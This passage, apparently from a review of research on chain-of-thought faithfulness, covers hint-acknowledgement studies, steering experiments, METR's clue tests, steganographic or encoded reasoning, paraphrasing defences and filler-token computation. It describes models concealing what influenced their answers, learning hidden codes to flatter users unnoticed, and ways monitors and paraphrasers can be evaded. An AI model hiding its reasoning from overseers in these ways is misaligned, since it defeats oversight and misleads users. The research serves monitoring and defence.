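| Tags in the prompt list this option as the answer | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorized access | 79.4 | 88.4 |

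For the professor hint, the Sonnet judge counts about half of the responses as faithful and the keyword search counts nearly all of them. The keyword search accepts any mention of the professor, while the judge had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the professor's opinion. A model can easily mention the professor and then argue from the subject matter. In a companion paper on the choice of classifier, Young (2026) argues that faithfulness measured this way is not an objective property of a model that a single percentage can capture. The rise from 39% to 74.8% is therefore weak evidence that R1 became more open. It is safer to compare results within one study that uses the same judge throughout.

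Many users see only a model's final answer, which often omits a hint that the reasoning mentioned. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced the answer. In 55.4% of them, the reasoning mentioned the hint and the final answer did not. The reverse happened in 0.5%. These counts also rely on keywords, so they show that a model mentioned the hint, not that it admitted the hint decided its answer.

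A model that rarely follows hints may still conceal the ones it does follow. *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* separately plots how often a range of recent models follow hints and how often they conceal doing so. Gemini 3 Flash followed a simple cue most often but ranked near the middle for concealing it. GPT-5.5 concealed the most, though it followed the cue only moderately often.

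Whether a model acknowledges a hint may also depend on whether the hint is helpful or harmful. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. The gap is hard to interpret because a model given a helpful hint may also work out the right answer itself, in which case it has less to acknowledge.

### Finding the answer before the reasoning starts

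Experiments with hints show that something unstated affected the answer, but not when the model settled on that answer. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) looked for the answer in the hidden states at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. They call an answer that is fixed at this point "pre-committed".

They tested five small chat models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, on four kinds of two-way question. One asks whether a sentence about sport is plausible. For each task the researchers took 500 training questions, averaged the hidden states that preceded a final "yes", and subtracted the average of those that preceded a final "no":

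w = μ(yes) − μ(no)

The result, w, is a direction in the space of hidden states. To predict the answer to a new question, they measured how closely its hidden state lined up with w. They scored the predictions by AUC, which is the chance that a random "yes" question lines up more closely with w than a random "no" question. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The results for Gemma 2 9B were as follows.

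| Task | Accuracy without reasoning (%) | Accuracy with reasoning (%) | AUC before reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 87.4 | 87.8 | 0.999 |
| Judging social behaviour | 89.8 | 88.6 | 0.996 |
| Plausibility of sports sentences | 77.8 | 89.0 | 0.956 |
| Logical deduction | 65.4 | 89.6 | 0.878 |

The answer was easiest to predict on the tasks where reasoning helped least. For the other four models, the AUC on logical deduction was between 0.69 and 0.78, so those models probably did much of the deduction while writing. Even where the AUC is high, the probe may be detecting a general concept, such as "implausible", from which the answer usually follows. Cox and colleagues think this is the most likely explanation.

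To find out whether this direction affects the answer, they added a multiple of w to the hidden state at every position after the prompt, a technique called steering:

new x = x + αw

Here x is the hidden state and α sets the strength and sign of the push. As a control, they pushed equally hard in a random direction perpendicular to w. Pushing along w flipped more answers in every comparison, and the difference was largest in the two biggest models. A strong random push also flipped up to about half the answers, as one would expect if the model were so disrupted that it could only guess between two options.

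The steered models justified their new answers in two main ways. Sometimes they made up a fact. Asked whether a sentence about sport was plausible, a model that had been answering correctly now wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and concluded that the sentence was plausible. At other times the facts they stated were true, but the conclusion didn't follow from them. Some strongly steered models made both errors in the same answer.

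When a model writes true premises and then gives an answer that contradicts them, the answer can't have come from the argument, but an invented fact that implies the answer may well have helped to produce it. Cox and colleagues also steered the model at the positions where it wrote its final answer, so some answers could have flipped because the steering acted directly on the answer word. They acknowledge this and leave the fix, stopping the steering before the answer, to later work. In the one reasoning model they tried, probes had some success at predicting the answer, but steering seldom changed it.

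Another of their results complicates the idea of a fixed answer. Replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, so the models could usually reach the same answer without it. But on the anachronisms task, replacing the reasoning with an argument for the opposite answer changed more than half of each model's answers.

### A missing cause is different from an idle text

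A model's written reasoning may leave out something that influenced the answer (omission), or it may have no effect on the answer (idleness). The two are easy to confuse, but they have different tests. Planting a hint tests for omission, and truncating the reasoning tests for idleness. Lanham and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that post-hoc reasoning can still be faithful, and that reasoning can be unfaithful without being post-hoc.

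Suppose a professor's hint favours option B. The model writes an argument that emphasises the evidence for B and omits the evidence for C, then relies on that argument to choose B. The text doesn't mention the hint, but it does affect the answer, since a fairer argument would have led to C. Now suppose a model writes "I remember this one, it's 80" and answers 80. That text is accurate, but the model would have given the same answer without it.

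The two faults also tend to occur on different questions. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found unfaithful explanations mostly on questions where the model's initial belief was weak, and answers that stayed the same with and without reasoning mostly where it was strong. This makes sense because both hints and reasoning can change a model's answer most easily when its initial belief is weak.

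In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava measured how much of a hint's effect passes through the model's written reasoning. Using three small models, they combined prompts and reasoning from different runs and measured the probability of the hinted answer. Adding the hint to the prompt while keeping the reasoning written without it gives the direct effect. Removing the hint from the prompt while keeping the reasoning written with it gives the indirect effect.

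In a made-up example, the hinted answer has a probability of 10% with neither the hint nor the influenced reasoning. Adding the hint but keeping the old reasoning raises it to 30%, a direct effect of 20 points. Using the influenced reasoning without the hint raises it to 40%, an indirect effect of 30 points. In that case, much of the hint's effect comes through the reasoning text, even if the text never mentions the hint.

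With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for every model and task. The direct effect was generally larger than the indirect effect when tags in the prompt gave the answer outright, and generally smaller when the hint was only a pattern of black squares marking the answers. Unmentioned hints can therefore act through the argument, particularly when they are subtle. However, the reasoning sometimes states an answer, and Garcia found that a model can copy a stated answer without following the argument, so some of the indirect effect may come from copying.

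*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted reasons directly into the models' reasoning. One inserted line told the model to leave Einstein out of its answer because fringe groups had adopted his name. The paper reports that such lines shaped what the models wrote next, but the models did not disclose this influence when they later explained their answers.

### Does silence about a hint make the rest unfaithful?

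Zaman and Srivastava argue that an explanation that doesn't mention the professor may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, because any written account leaves out most of what a model computes. The reasons it does give may still have affected the answer. To support this, they applied other tests of faithfulness to explanations that never mentioned a hint. In some of their models, at least half of these explanations passed another test. One such test checks whether the answer changes when researchers train the model to forget a step in the explanation.

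*Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* offers a reason why models leave the hint out of their explanations. Sentences in a chain of thought mostly help the model solve the problem, and naming the source of a hunch may not help with that. The post also argues that such reasoning is often not purely post-hoc.

A further argument from Zaman and Srivastava is weaker. They sampled many explanations per question and found that, with the professor hint, the chance of at least one mention of the hint rose steeply with the number of samples, reaching nearly 90% for Gemma 3 4B with 16 samples. They take this as a sign that single explanations are incomplete for lack of space. But a model that mentioned the hint only 13% of the time, independently in each sample, would also reach 89% in 16 samples. An overseer usually reads only one explanation, and most of that model's explanations would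 omit the hint. For the other two kinds of hint, extra samples hardly raised the chance of a mention.

It seems right that a model's silence about a hint doesn't make the rest of its text false. But the omitted cause is often the one an overseer most wants to know about. If a model favours a job applicant because of their sex and then justifies the choice with true facts about their experience, the explanation hides the bias even though the facts may be relevant. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, in a 2026 version that adds reasoning models, claims only that missing hint words do not by themselves prove unfaithfulness.

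### Clues that a model cannot use without writing

Most planted hints state the answer, so a model can use them without any reasoning. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied hints that take work to use. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3 235B clues of varying difficulty. In one clue, a note about a software change gave the expected answer as 4,002 plus the number of characters in a Latin phrase. The phrase has 54 characters, so the answer is 4,056.

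METR first corrected a flaw in the multiple-choice design. If a model gets a question wrong without a clue and right with one, researchers usually credit the clue. But when METR asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet a set of questions twice with no clue, the model got 52 wrong the first time and 16 of those right the second time. Some apparent concealment in earlier studies may just be a lucky second attempt. METR therefore switched to mathematics problems with whole-number answers, which are hard to guess, and kept only those that a model failed in all ten attempts.

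The researchers then measured each model's no-CoT baseline for the clue alone, and treated a clue as needing reasoning if that baseline was 1% or less. In three of the 21,272 runs with such clues, the model may have neither mentioned the clue nor shown how it worked the clue out.

This result depends on a lenient definition of faithfulness. In an invented example from METR, the clue gives the answer as 7 + 8 × 2. The model writes that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, adds 7, and answers 23. This counts as faithful because the model shows the whole calculation, even though it lies about where the numbers came from. Under the stricter rule that the model must mention the clue, the models often failed even on hard clues, although they still used their written reasoning to work out the answer.

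METR also had OpenAI's o3 read the reasoning, without seeing the clue, and decide whether the model had used one. o3 caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that didn't. It did almost as well on clues that needed no reasoning, probably because a model that can't solve a problem can't easily write a convincing solution. The main finding stayed the same when outside testers tried to make the models conceal their use of hard clues.

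The detector would be less reliable in practice. If one run in 1,000 used a clue, a detector with this error rate would raise about 38 false alarms for each real case. METR acknowledges that the comparison was also too easy, because only the runs with clues involved unsolvable problems and an unusual prompt that pushed the models to use the clues. Testers also used only prompting to get the models to conceal their use of clues, and a model that learned to conceal through training might do better.

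### Defences against rationalization

A user or developer can check a model by comparing its answers to altered versions of a prompt. Asking R1 about Carson City and Cape May County in both orders would expose a contradiction about 60% of the time if each question were asked once, and nearly always if each were asked several times. The contradiction doesn't show which answer is right, but it is a good reason to distrust both arguments. The method works only when someone knows how the alteration should affect the answer, and it can't detect a bias that nobody thought to test for. Passing the check is therefore weak evidence of faithfulness. Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that written reasoning is more useful for rejecting unreliable answers than for certifying good ones.

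Developers can also train a model to be consistent. Arcuschin and colleagues describe two examples. Chua and colleagues trained a model to give the same answer with and without a bias in the prompt, and training on one kind of bias carried over to eight others. Hase and Potts (2026) used reversed questions much like those of Arcuschin and colleagues, and their method raised monitoring accuracy by 35 percentage points. Consistency training addresses a hint's influence on the answer more than it addresses the explanation, because a model that ignores the hint has no influence to disclose. Even a perfectly consistent model can still rely on something it never mentions.

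A different kind of training teaches models to admit the influence. In 2025, Turpin and colleagues used a method called verbalization fine-tuning to cut undetected cases from 88% to 6%. Zaman and Srivastava doubt that this will generalize, since the test cases closely resembled the training cases.

The METR results suggest relying on a model's written reasoning only for tasks that the model fails without it. A model can take account of an applicant's race or flatter a user without writing any steps, so METR warns that the reasoning may show no sign of either. Planning complicated sabotage probably does require written steps, at least for the models METR tested. GPT-6 Astra can do much more without writing than its predecessors could, so developers would need to measure the no-CoT baseline again for each new model. The necessity metric of Liu and colleagues is one way to do this. METR also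 suggests making misbehaviour harder, so that a model has to reason about it in writing. For example, a model may be able to tell a single lie without any reasoning, but if an overseer questions two copies separately, both have to arrive at the same lie.

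## Reasoning carried in the choice of words, and paraphrasing as the remedy

Even when a model cannot do a task without writing, people may not be able to read the reasoning in what it writes. The model could record an intermediate result in its choice of words and rely on those words later. The 2023 paraphrase test found no sign of this in Anthropic's model. A few months later, in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, Roger and Greenblatt (2023) asked whether a model could learn to encode its reasoning this way, and whether paraphrasing the text would prevent it.

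Like Lanham and colleagues, Roger and Greenblatt expected the pressure to encode reasoning to come from training that rewards correct answers but penalizes some of the steps that lead to them. Human writing contains very few such codes, but reinforcement learning can teach behaviour that is rare in human text. They also point to CycleGAN, an image-translation model that Chu and colleagues studied in 2017. It had learned to hide information in the pictures it produced, which let it reconstruct the originals more accurately.

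A working code would let a model do much longer chains of hidden reasoning. Without one, the number of hidden steps in a chain is limited to about the number of layers. A code could let each pass through the layers continue from where the last one stopped, which would raise the limit to the number of layers times the number of tokens. A model with 80 layers that writes 1,000 tokens could then take up to 80,000 hidden steps in sequence instead of about 80.

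### A code that helped a model flatter its users

Roger and Greenblatt trained GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, to answer political questions with the choice that the user would agree with. Each user supplied a short biography that revealed their politics only indirectly. A user might say that they were born in 1950 and liked the president elected when they were 22. The model would have to work out that the election was in 1972, recall that Nixon, a Republican, won it, and infer that the user is probably conservative.

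The researchers fine-tuned copies of the model on 2,000 example answers each. Copies trained to answer immediately agreed with the user 54% of the time, barely better than chance. Copies trained to reason openly could do the task, but readers could see them working out the user's politics. Other copies learned to open with a bland sentence whose wording encoded an intermediate result under a private convention. These agreed with the user 80% of the time, and nothing in their text looked like flattery.

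The 80% is an average over six training runs, and in two of them the model did not learn to use the code accurately. If those two scored about 54%, the other four must have averaged about 93%.

The opening sentence helped the model answer, although its ordinary meaning had nothing to do with the answer. As a control, Roger and Greenblatt trained a model to start with one of the same sentences picked at random. This model wrote the same kind of text and had similar room for extra computation, but it did no better than the copies that answered immediately. The gain therefore came from the match between the wording and the user's biography, not from the extra tokens or the sentence's ordinary meaning.

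This experiment shows that a model can use a code that people teach it. The code carried a single intermediate result rather than a long argument.

### How much survives a paraphrase

Roger and Greenblatt tested paraphrasing on programs they wrote to hide messages in ordinary answers, because they knew of no language model that used a naturally occurring code. They adapted some of the programs from techniques for marking text as machine-written. The programs could call on language models and run for many steps, so they could probably hide more than a 2023 model could on its own. A defence that worked against the programs should therefore also work against such a model.

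In each trial, a program hid a random string of bits in the answer to a user's question. A paraphraser reworded the answer, and a decoder then tried to recover the bits. The paraphraser was GPT-3.5 Turbo, even when the more capable GPT-4 had written the answer. A paraphraser has to be fairly weak because a stronger one might detect the hidden message and preserve it.

If the decoder recovers an n-bit message in a fraction f of the trials, and guesses at random in the rest, the number of bits that get through is

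C = n − f·log₂(1/f) − (1 − f)·log₂((2ⁿ − 1)/(1 − f))

For a 4-bit message that the decoder recovers half the time, this gives 4 − 0.5 − 2.45, or about 1.05 bits. The result is well below 2 bits because the decoder's correct guesses can't be distinguished from its wrong ones. The formula underestimates the information transmitted when a failed message is only partly scrambled, but two other estimates gave similar results.

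Before paraphrasing, some programs could hide several bits in an answer without noticeably lowering its quality. After paraphrasing, the amount was almost always below 2 bits. To account for answer length, Roger and Greenblatt convert this to bits per kilobyte, which is about 1,000 characters or roughly 170 words of English. The set with the shortest answers averaged 748 characters per answer, so 2 bits per answer is about 2.7 bits per kilobyte. The set with the longest averaged 1,310 characters, which gives about 1.5. The paper's headline limit of 3 bits per kilobyte therefore looks like the figure for the shortest answers, rounded up.

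Three bits per kilobyte is very little to reason with. The biographies referred to 18 different elections, so specifying one takes log₂ 18, or about 4.2 bits. At that rate, a model would need about 1,400 characters to pass on a single election year, which had previously taken one sentence.

At the same rate, a chain of thought of 100,000 characters could still carry 300 bits. Roger and Greenblatt propose paraphrasing in stages while the model is still writing, so that only a few bits pass from one stage to the next. This would make extended hidden reasoning very slow, but it would help less where a single bit matters, such as whether to go ahead with a plan.

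The limit holds only if the paraphraser sees the question and keeps only what is relevant to it, and if a separate check penalizes answers that look abnormal. Future models might also find subtler codes than the researchers' programs used.

### What paraphrasing costs

At October 2023 prices, having GPT-3.5 Turbo reword GPT-4's answers added 5% to the cost and about 50% to the waiting time. An automatic judge scored the reworded answers to general requests 8% lower. On AQuA, the set of algebra problems from the 2023 tests, the loss was very small. But the judge rated how good the AQuA reasoning looked and ignored whether the final answer was correct, so this is weak evidence that rewording preserved the mathematics.

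A weak paraphraser may understand a difficult passage but be unable to write an equally good alternative, or it may not understand the passage well enough to know what it can change. For example, it may not know whether swapping two function calls in a computer program is harmless or would break the program. Roger and Greenblatt suggest penalizing text that is hard to paraphrase, for example by enforcing strict coding standards. They also warn that the defence could become impractical if the best models become far more capable than the best model that is unable to use encoded reasoning.

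Paraphrasing is also difficult to time. Rewording a finished chain of thought achieves little, because the model has already used the original. If the text is reworded midway, the model has to continue from text unlike its own. Roger (2025) found in exploratory tests that this can distract a model even if its reasoning contains no hidden code (*Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?*). Just asking the model to split its thoughts into marked blocks, without rewording anything, lowered its accuracy on mathematics problems by 7%.

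### Codes since 2023

Roger and Greenblatt's models are now several generations old, and later studies have tested some of their predictions. Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, found that training pressure on the reasoning text can produce encodings that the model relies on for its answers. *Conceptual Steganography* (2026) found that some hidden content survives ordinary paraphrasing, although paraphrasing aimed at the specific feature of the text that carries it weakens it considerably. Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026), in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, found that models learn to reason illegibly far more easily than they learn to hide reasoning inside innocent text, except on one task that made hiding unusually easy.

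If this difference holds in ordinary training, a code is more likely to appear first as gibberish. That would be easier to deal with, because a reader would at least know that something is wrong.

Developers have also looked for codes in their own models. Roger took 10,000 correct chains of thought for math problems from an early version of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet reword them. Roger then trained one copy of the underlying base model on the originals and another on the rewordings. Each copy solved new problems with no paraphrasing along the way. If the original reasoning had depended on a code, the copy trained on rewordings should have done worse, but the two were almost equally accurate.

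In a comment on the post, Roger uses this result to estimate a rough upper limit on how much a code in the wording could add to accuracy. From looking at the paraphrases, he judges that rewording probably broke at least a fifth of any link between the wording and the answer. A code could then account for at most five times the measured difference in accuracy, or about 7 percentage points, whereas reasoning as a whole added more than 50. The 7-point limit is only as reliable as his judgement of the paraphrases.

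Anthropic included a similar test in its April 2026 system card for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. *Section 4b*, a third-party summary of the card, reports about 86% accuracy after training on either original or reworded reasoning, and 16% after training on empty reasoning. Both tests used mathematics, where a model has little reason to hide anything. Roger also says that codes carried in the meaning of the text are more worrying because paraphrasing would not remove them.

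### What a failed paraphrase test proves

Suppose that a model answers 85% of questions correctly, but only 70% after someone rewords its reasoning. The drop may be because the original wording carried encoded reasoning, or because the rewording lost a fact the model needed. If a paraphraser changes "at least four televisions" to "more than four televisions", the sentence still reads well, but the calculation that depends on it may now be wrong. Technical text is full of phrases like this, where a small change in wording changes the meaning.

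One of Roger's published examples contains two slips of this kind. The original gives the sine of 30° as 1/2, which the paraphrase changes to "about 1/2". Later the model double-checks a correct calculation, and the paraphrase introduces the check with "This is wrong." Such slips did little harm on average, since overall accuracy barely changed. But a model continuing from a paraphrase like the second could easily look for a nonexistent error.

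In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) measured how much a paraphraser damages hidden messages. They trained models to hide the right decision on a loan application in a summary of it, and to read the decision back from the summary. The applicants' finances alone predicted the decision about 70% of the time, but with any of six codes, the models were right every time.

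A gentle paraphraser, with instructions adapted from Roger's, left accuracy at 84% or higher for five of the six codes. A more thorough one cut accuracy to between 38% and 74% for four of the codes but barely lowered it for the other two. In those two, the signal lay in what the summary stated, so a paraphrase that keeps the meaning has to keep the signal too.

The thorough paraphraser also damaged the content of 16% of the summaries, compared with 3% for the gentle one, according to a language model that checked them against the originals. In one case, annual expenses of $18,742 became monthly expenses of the same amount. In another, 12 years became "a decade and a half".

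To measure the effect of such damage alone, Anwar and colleagues paraphrased 2,000 summaries that contained no code. For a model trained to judge ordinary summaries, accuracy fell from 67% to 59% on applications that deserved rejection and rose from 71% to 74% on those that deserved approval. The paraphrases had described high expenses and other bad signs more vaguely.

A fall in accuracy after paraphrasing therefore shows either that the paraphrase lost something that mattered or that the new style confused the model. It does not show that the lost part was a code. Unchanged accuracy does not rule out a code either, since the code may have survived the rewording. In Roger's version, the base model may also have never learned the code from the original reasoning. Its accuracy would then be the same with both kinds of training, even if the model that wrote the reasoning had relied on a code.

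A tester can reduce the doubt about why accuracy fell after paraphrasing by checking the paraphrase's numbers, units and conditions against the original, and by paraphrasing text known to contain no encoded reasoning. If accuracy falls as much on that text, encoded reasoning isn't needed to explain the drop.

### Measuring hidden content by who can use it

Anwar and colleagues propose a measure that does not depend on a paraphraser. The classical approach to detecting hidden messages compares a suspicious text with a sample known to contain none. Nobody has such a sample of a model's reasoning, and a perfect code would look no different from it anyway. Since a code is only worth using if it helps someone, Anwar and colleagues measure how much a text improves the decisions of different readers.

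They compare a reader who can decode the text with a similarly capable reader who cannot. When a model reasons to itself, the first reader is the model that wrote the text, and the second is a trusted model that does not know the code. Both attempt the same task, with and without the text, and both have to answer at once so that they cannot add reasoning of their own. For each reader, the value of the text is

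I = U(with the text) − U(without it)

where U is the best average score the reader can achieve, such as its accuracy. The "steganographic gap" is the difference between the two values, and dividing it by the first reader's gain gives a normalised version:

gap = I(can decode) − I(cannot decode)

normalised gap = gap ÷ I(can decode)

In an invented example, both readers get 50% of the questions right without the text. With it, the reader who knows the code gets 90% and the other gets 60%. Their gains are 40 and 10 points, so the gap is 30 points. The normalised gap is 30/40, or 0.75, which means that three quarters of the useful information in the text is available only to the reader who knows the code. If the text were plain English, both readers should reach about 90% and the gap would be close to zero.

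Anwar and colleagues tested the measure on models they had trained to use private vocabularies while keeping track of a coin. One model gained 52 points of accuracy from its own reasoning. The normalised gap was 0.92 for a reader with none of the vocabulary. A reader with half of it gained 37 points, and the gap was 0.29. When the same model wrote and read the reasoning, the gap was about zero.

The measure also distinguishes a private code from a signal that anyone can read. In another loan experiment, a model learned to convey a decision indirectly, through cues that an untrained model could also pick up. Both readers predicted the decision correctly 88% of the time, so there was no positive gap, even though the summary did not state the real reason.

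A gap can also appear because the second reader is weaker or unfamiliar with the text's style. In the six-code experiment, the reader without the code scored 48% on one set of summaries. When it rewrote them in its own style before deciding, its score rose to 65% and the gap shrank from 52 points to 35. Anwar and colleagues recommend trying several readers of different abilities. If even very capable readers cannot close the gap, a code becomes a better explanation.

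The result also depends on the task. For the same partly scrambled text, the gap can be near zero when the task is to predict the answer to a mathematics problem, because the numbers are still readable, but large when the task is to detect a remark about being tested. A tester who chooses the wrong task will miss the hidden content. A model could also hide its advantage by doing badly on purpose, or by acting on the information only after the test.

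Despite these limits, the measure helps interpret a failed paraphrase test. A paraphrase that damages the facts should hurt both readers, whereas one that breaks a code should hurt only the reader who knew it. The separation is imperfect, because after the thorough paraphrase, models that knew the code sometimes did up to 32 points worse than the reader without it. They had learned to depend on a signal that was now missing or misleading.

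Anwar and colleagues also used the gap to train a better paraphraser. An ordinary paraphraser can reduce the gap just by making the text less useful to the model that wrote it. They rewarded theirs for reducing the gap and penalized it when the model's answer changed, so it had to make the hidden content readable instead of deleting it, which is better for an overseer. This almost eliminated the gap on the coin task. But the training relied on a task with known answers and a model that used a known code.

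### Reading the code from the hidden states

Someone with access to a model's hidden states may be able to translate its reasoning without knowing the code. Fang and Marks (2025), in *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, tried this on a model that reasoned in a simple cipher. They collected English reasoning from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, an open reasoning model, on a large set of prompts and converted the reasoning into the cipher. Then they fine-tuned the model on about 85,500 of these examples, leaving the final answers in English.

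They wrote 50 test questions that each require two intermediate steps. One asks for the capital of the state where the first American woman in space was born. The model has to identify Sally Ride and then California before it can answer Sacramento. Its enciphered reasoning usually contained the right steps, naming the correct person 73.5% of the time and the correct state 83.7% of the time.

Fang and Marks read the hidden states with the logit lens. This technique takes the model's final step, which turns a hidden state into probabilities for the next token, and applies it to a hidden state from an earlier layer. The result shows which word that state most resembles. Although the model was writing in cipher, the hidden states in its intermediate and later layers often resembled the English word it was about to encipher. The match was best around layer 58.

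To reconstruct a whole chain of thought, Fang and Marks took the most likely word at each position and dropped repeats. A small language model turned the list into readable English, and a larger one graded how closely the result matched the true reasoning. They could recover the true reasoning because they knew the cipher. Reconstructions from layer 58 scored much higher than those from layer 40. Averaging over neighbouring layers added little, but keeping only the words above a confidence threshold improved the score significantly. Fang and Marks describe the accuracy of the reconstructions as substantial. The grades measure overall resemblance, so they do not show how often a reconstruction would preserve one critical detail.

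The translation itself uses neither the cipher's key nor any examples of correct translations, but Fang and Marks identified layer 58 by comparing the model's internal words with the true English. Someone facing an unknown code would have to choose a layer another way, perhaps by checking which one yields coherent text.

This was also a favourable case. The model learned to encipher reasoning it could already do in English, and the fine-tuning changed it only lightly, so it may have kept thinking in English and translated at the end. The cipher also maps each word directly onto an English word. Fang and Marks expect that a code learned through reinforcement learning could be more complex, with hidden states further from English. The result is good evidence that a model's hidden states can be readable even when its chain of thought is not, but it doesn't show that the same method would work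 on a code the model developed itself.

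## Small transformers trained to compute over dots

Filler-token computation does not require a hidden code in the text. Rows of dots did not help Anthropic's model in 2023, but that result left open whether a transformer could learn to use them. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) tested this by training small transformers from scratch on problems designed to suit dots. With the right training, models given dots solved problems that similar models without dots failed to learn.

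### One question made of many small sums

The main problem is called 3SUM. The model receives a list of inputs, each a short row of digits, and has to say whether any three different inputs sum to zero in every digit position. The addition is modulo 10, which means that only the last digit of each total counts, so 10 counts as 0 and 12 as 2. In symbols, the answer is yes if there are three different positions i, j and k with

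x(i) + x(j) + x(k) = 0 (mod 10)

For the inputs A = (0,5), B = (7,5), C = (2,2) and D = (1,3), the first digits of B, C and D sum to 7 + 2 + 1 = 10, and their second digits sum to 5 + 2 + 3 = 10. Both totals are 0 modulo 10, so the answer is yes. The other three triples fail. A, B and C, for example, give (9,2).

Checking every triple is slow on longer lists, since 14 inputs make 364 triples. They make only 91 pairs, so it is quicker to add each pair and then look for the input that would bring the sum to zero. These are the pairs for the four inputs above:

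| Pair | Sum | Third input needed | In the list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | (7,0) | (3,0) | No |
| A, C | (2,7) | (8,3) | No |
| A, D | (1,8) | (9,2) | No |
| B, C | (9,7) | (1,3) | Yes, D |
| B, D | (8,8) | (2,2) | Yes, C |
| C, D | (3,5) | (7,5) | Yes, B |

The same triple appears three times because each of its pairs finds the remaining member.

No row of this table depends on another, so a transformer can work on all six at once if it has six spare positions. Suppose six dots follow the list. In one layer, the first dot's position attends to A and B and stores their sum, (7,0), in its hidden state. The second dot's position does the same for A and C, and so on. In the next layer, every dot's position attends to the whole list and looks for a third input that completes its sum. The fourth dot's position, which holds (9,7), finds D. The answer position then attends to all the dots and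 outputs yes if any of them found a match.

This takes three rounds of attention however long the list is, so a longer list needs more dots but no more layers. The dots are all the same token, so only a dot's position can determine which pair the model adds there. Pfau and colleagues supplied extra information about positions to make this easier.

### Results with and without dots

The model was a 34-million-parameter version of Llama, Meta's open model, with four layers and random starting weights. It trained on 10 million examples. In half of them, the text between the list and the answer gave the pair sums in a fixed order, much like the table, and in the other half dots replaced that text. For comparison, the researchers trained models of the same size to answer immediately, with 25 passes through the data instead of five.

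With three digits per input, models with and without dots could both solve lists of six inputs. At 12 inputs, accuracy was 100% with dots and 66% without, a filler uplift of 34 points. Pfau and colleagues call 66% near-random, so one answer was presumably more common than the other. The model that scored 66% had trained only on immediate answers, so an unfamiliar format cannot explain its failure.

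Giving each input more digits also made the problem harder. On lists of eight, dots helped only when each input had at least six digits, but on lists of ten, three digits were enough. The number of dots depends only on the length of the list, so fewer dots can help if the problem is more complex. Pfau and colleagues doubted that adding whole numbers would be complex enough for dots to help a large model.

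They take the failure at 12 inputs as a sign that a small transformer without dots lacks the capacity for the problem. They also mention a rough theoretical estimate, based on work by Sanford and colleagues, that a transformer with 10 million parameters could handle lists of up to 10,000 inputs, but they dismiss it as unrealistic because it ignores how hard such a solution would be to learn. They may be right about capacity, but difficulty in learning could also explain the failure at 12 inputs, since the model may have been able to represent a solution that training never found. Under either explanation, the dots made the problem learnable.

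### Checking that the dots matter

A model could reach 100% accuracy on inputs that contain dots without using the dots. To test this, Pfau and colleagues took a model that had learned to solve lists of 14 inputs with 184 dots. They froze everything below the last attention layer, then retrained that layer to answer from fewer dots. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of dots and reached 98% with 60% of them. This fits the pair-sum method well, because there are 91 pairs and about two dots for each, so a little over half of the dots should be enough.

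The retrained layer might itself have been solving the problem, using the extra positions as workspace. As a control, the researchers repeated the procedure with lists of ten single digits, a version of the problem that a model can solve without dots. The retrained layer scored 100% with 2% of the dots, the smallest share they tried. So a retrained layer does not need many dots when the problem can be solved without them.

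The control is inconclusive because a layer that already scores 100% cannot improve. But a whole four-layer model could not learn to solve long lists without dots, so a single retrained layer probably didn't solve them alone. Bharadwaj (2024), in *Understanding Hidden Computations in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, later found that numbers from the written solution ranked just below the dot among a similar model's candidate tokens. Those lists had only seven inputs, though, so the model may hardly have needed the dots.

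### When the key comes last

In the second problem, 2SUM-Transform, the model must count the pairs of inputs that sum to zero. A transformer can do this in a single pass, so the researchers disguised the inputs by shifting every digit. They used one of ten sets of shifts for each list, and only the list's last token identified which one.

To take an invented example, (3,4) and (7,6) sum to zero, but the shifts might turn them into (5,9) and (8,7). The model cannot recognize the pair while reading the list. Similarly, when a user pastes in a long document and asks a question at the end, the hidden states at the document's tokens cannot depend on the question, because no position can attend to later ones.

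The filler for this problem repeated the disguised inputs, with a dot after each one. The repetition added no new information, but it let the model process each input again after the shifts had been given. In the written version, the true digits replaced the dots.

| Text between the list and the answer | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Inputs repeated, with the true digits | 95.1 |
| Inputs repeated, with dots | 93.6 |
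| None | 78.7 |

Always giving the most common answer would score 63%. The filler gave about 90% of the benefit of writing out the true digits (14.9 of 16.4 percentage points). Each reported result is the best of five runs, and the runs varied considerably, so the 1.5-point difference between filler and true digits means little. This experiment is also weaker evidence than 3SUM that meaningless tokens can help, because the filler contained the inputs.

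### Why the models found dots hard to learn

The models did not learn to use dots without the written solutions in their training data. Pfau and colleagues trained three models on lists of 14 items with dots alone, and all three stayed at about 71% accuracy, no better than answering immediately.

A likely reason is that dots provide little training signal. When a model learns to write out pair sums, every wrong digit produces a correction. In a row of dots, the correct next token is nearly always another dot, so only the final yes or no depends on the problem. The model would have to learn from that answer alone that the first position should add A and B, the second A and C, and so on for 91 pairs. It learned what to compute at each position from the written solutions, and could then do the same computation where the text had only dots.

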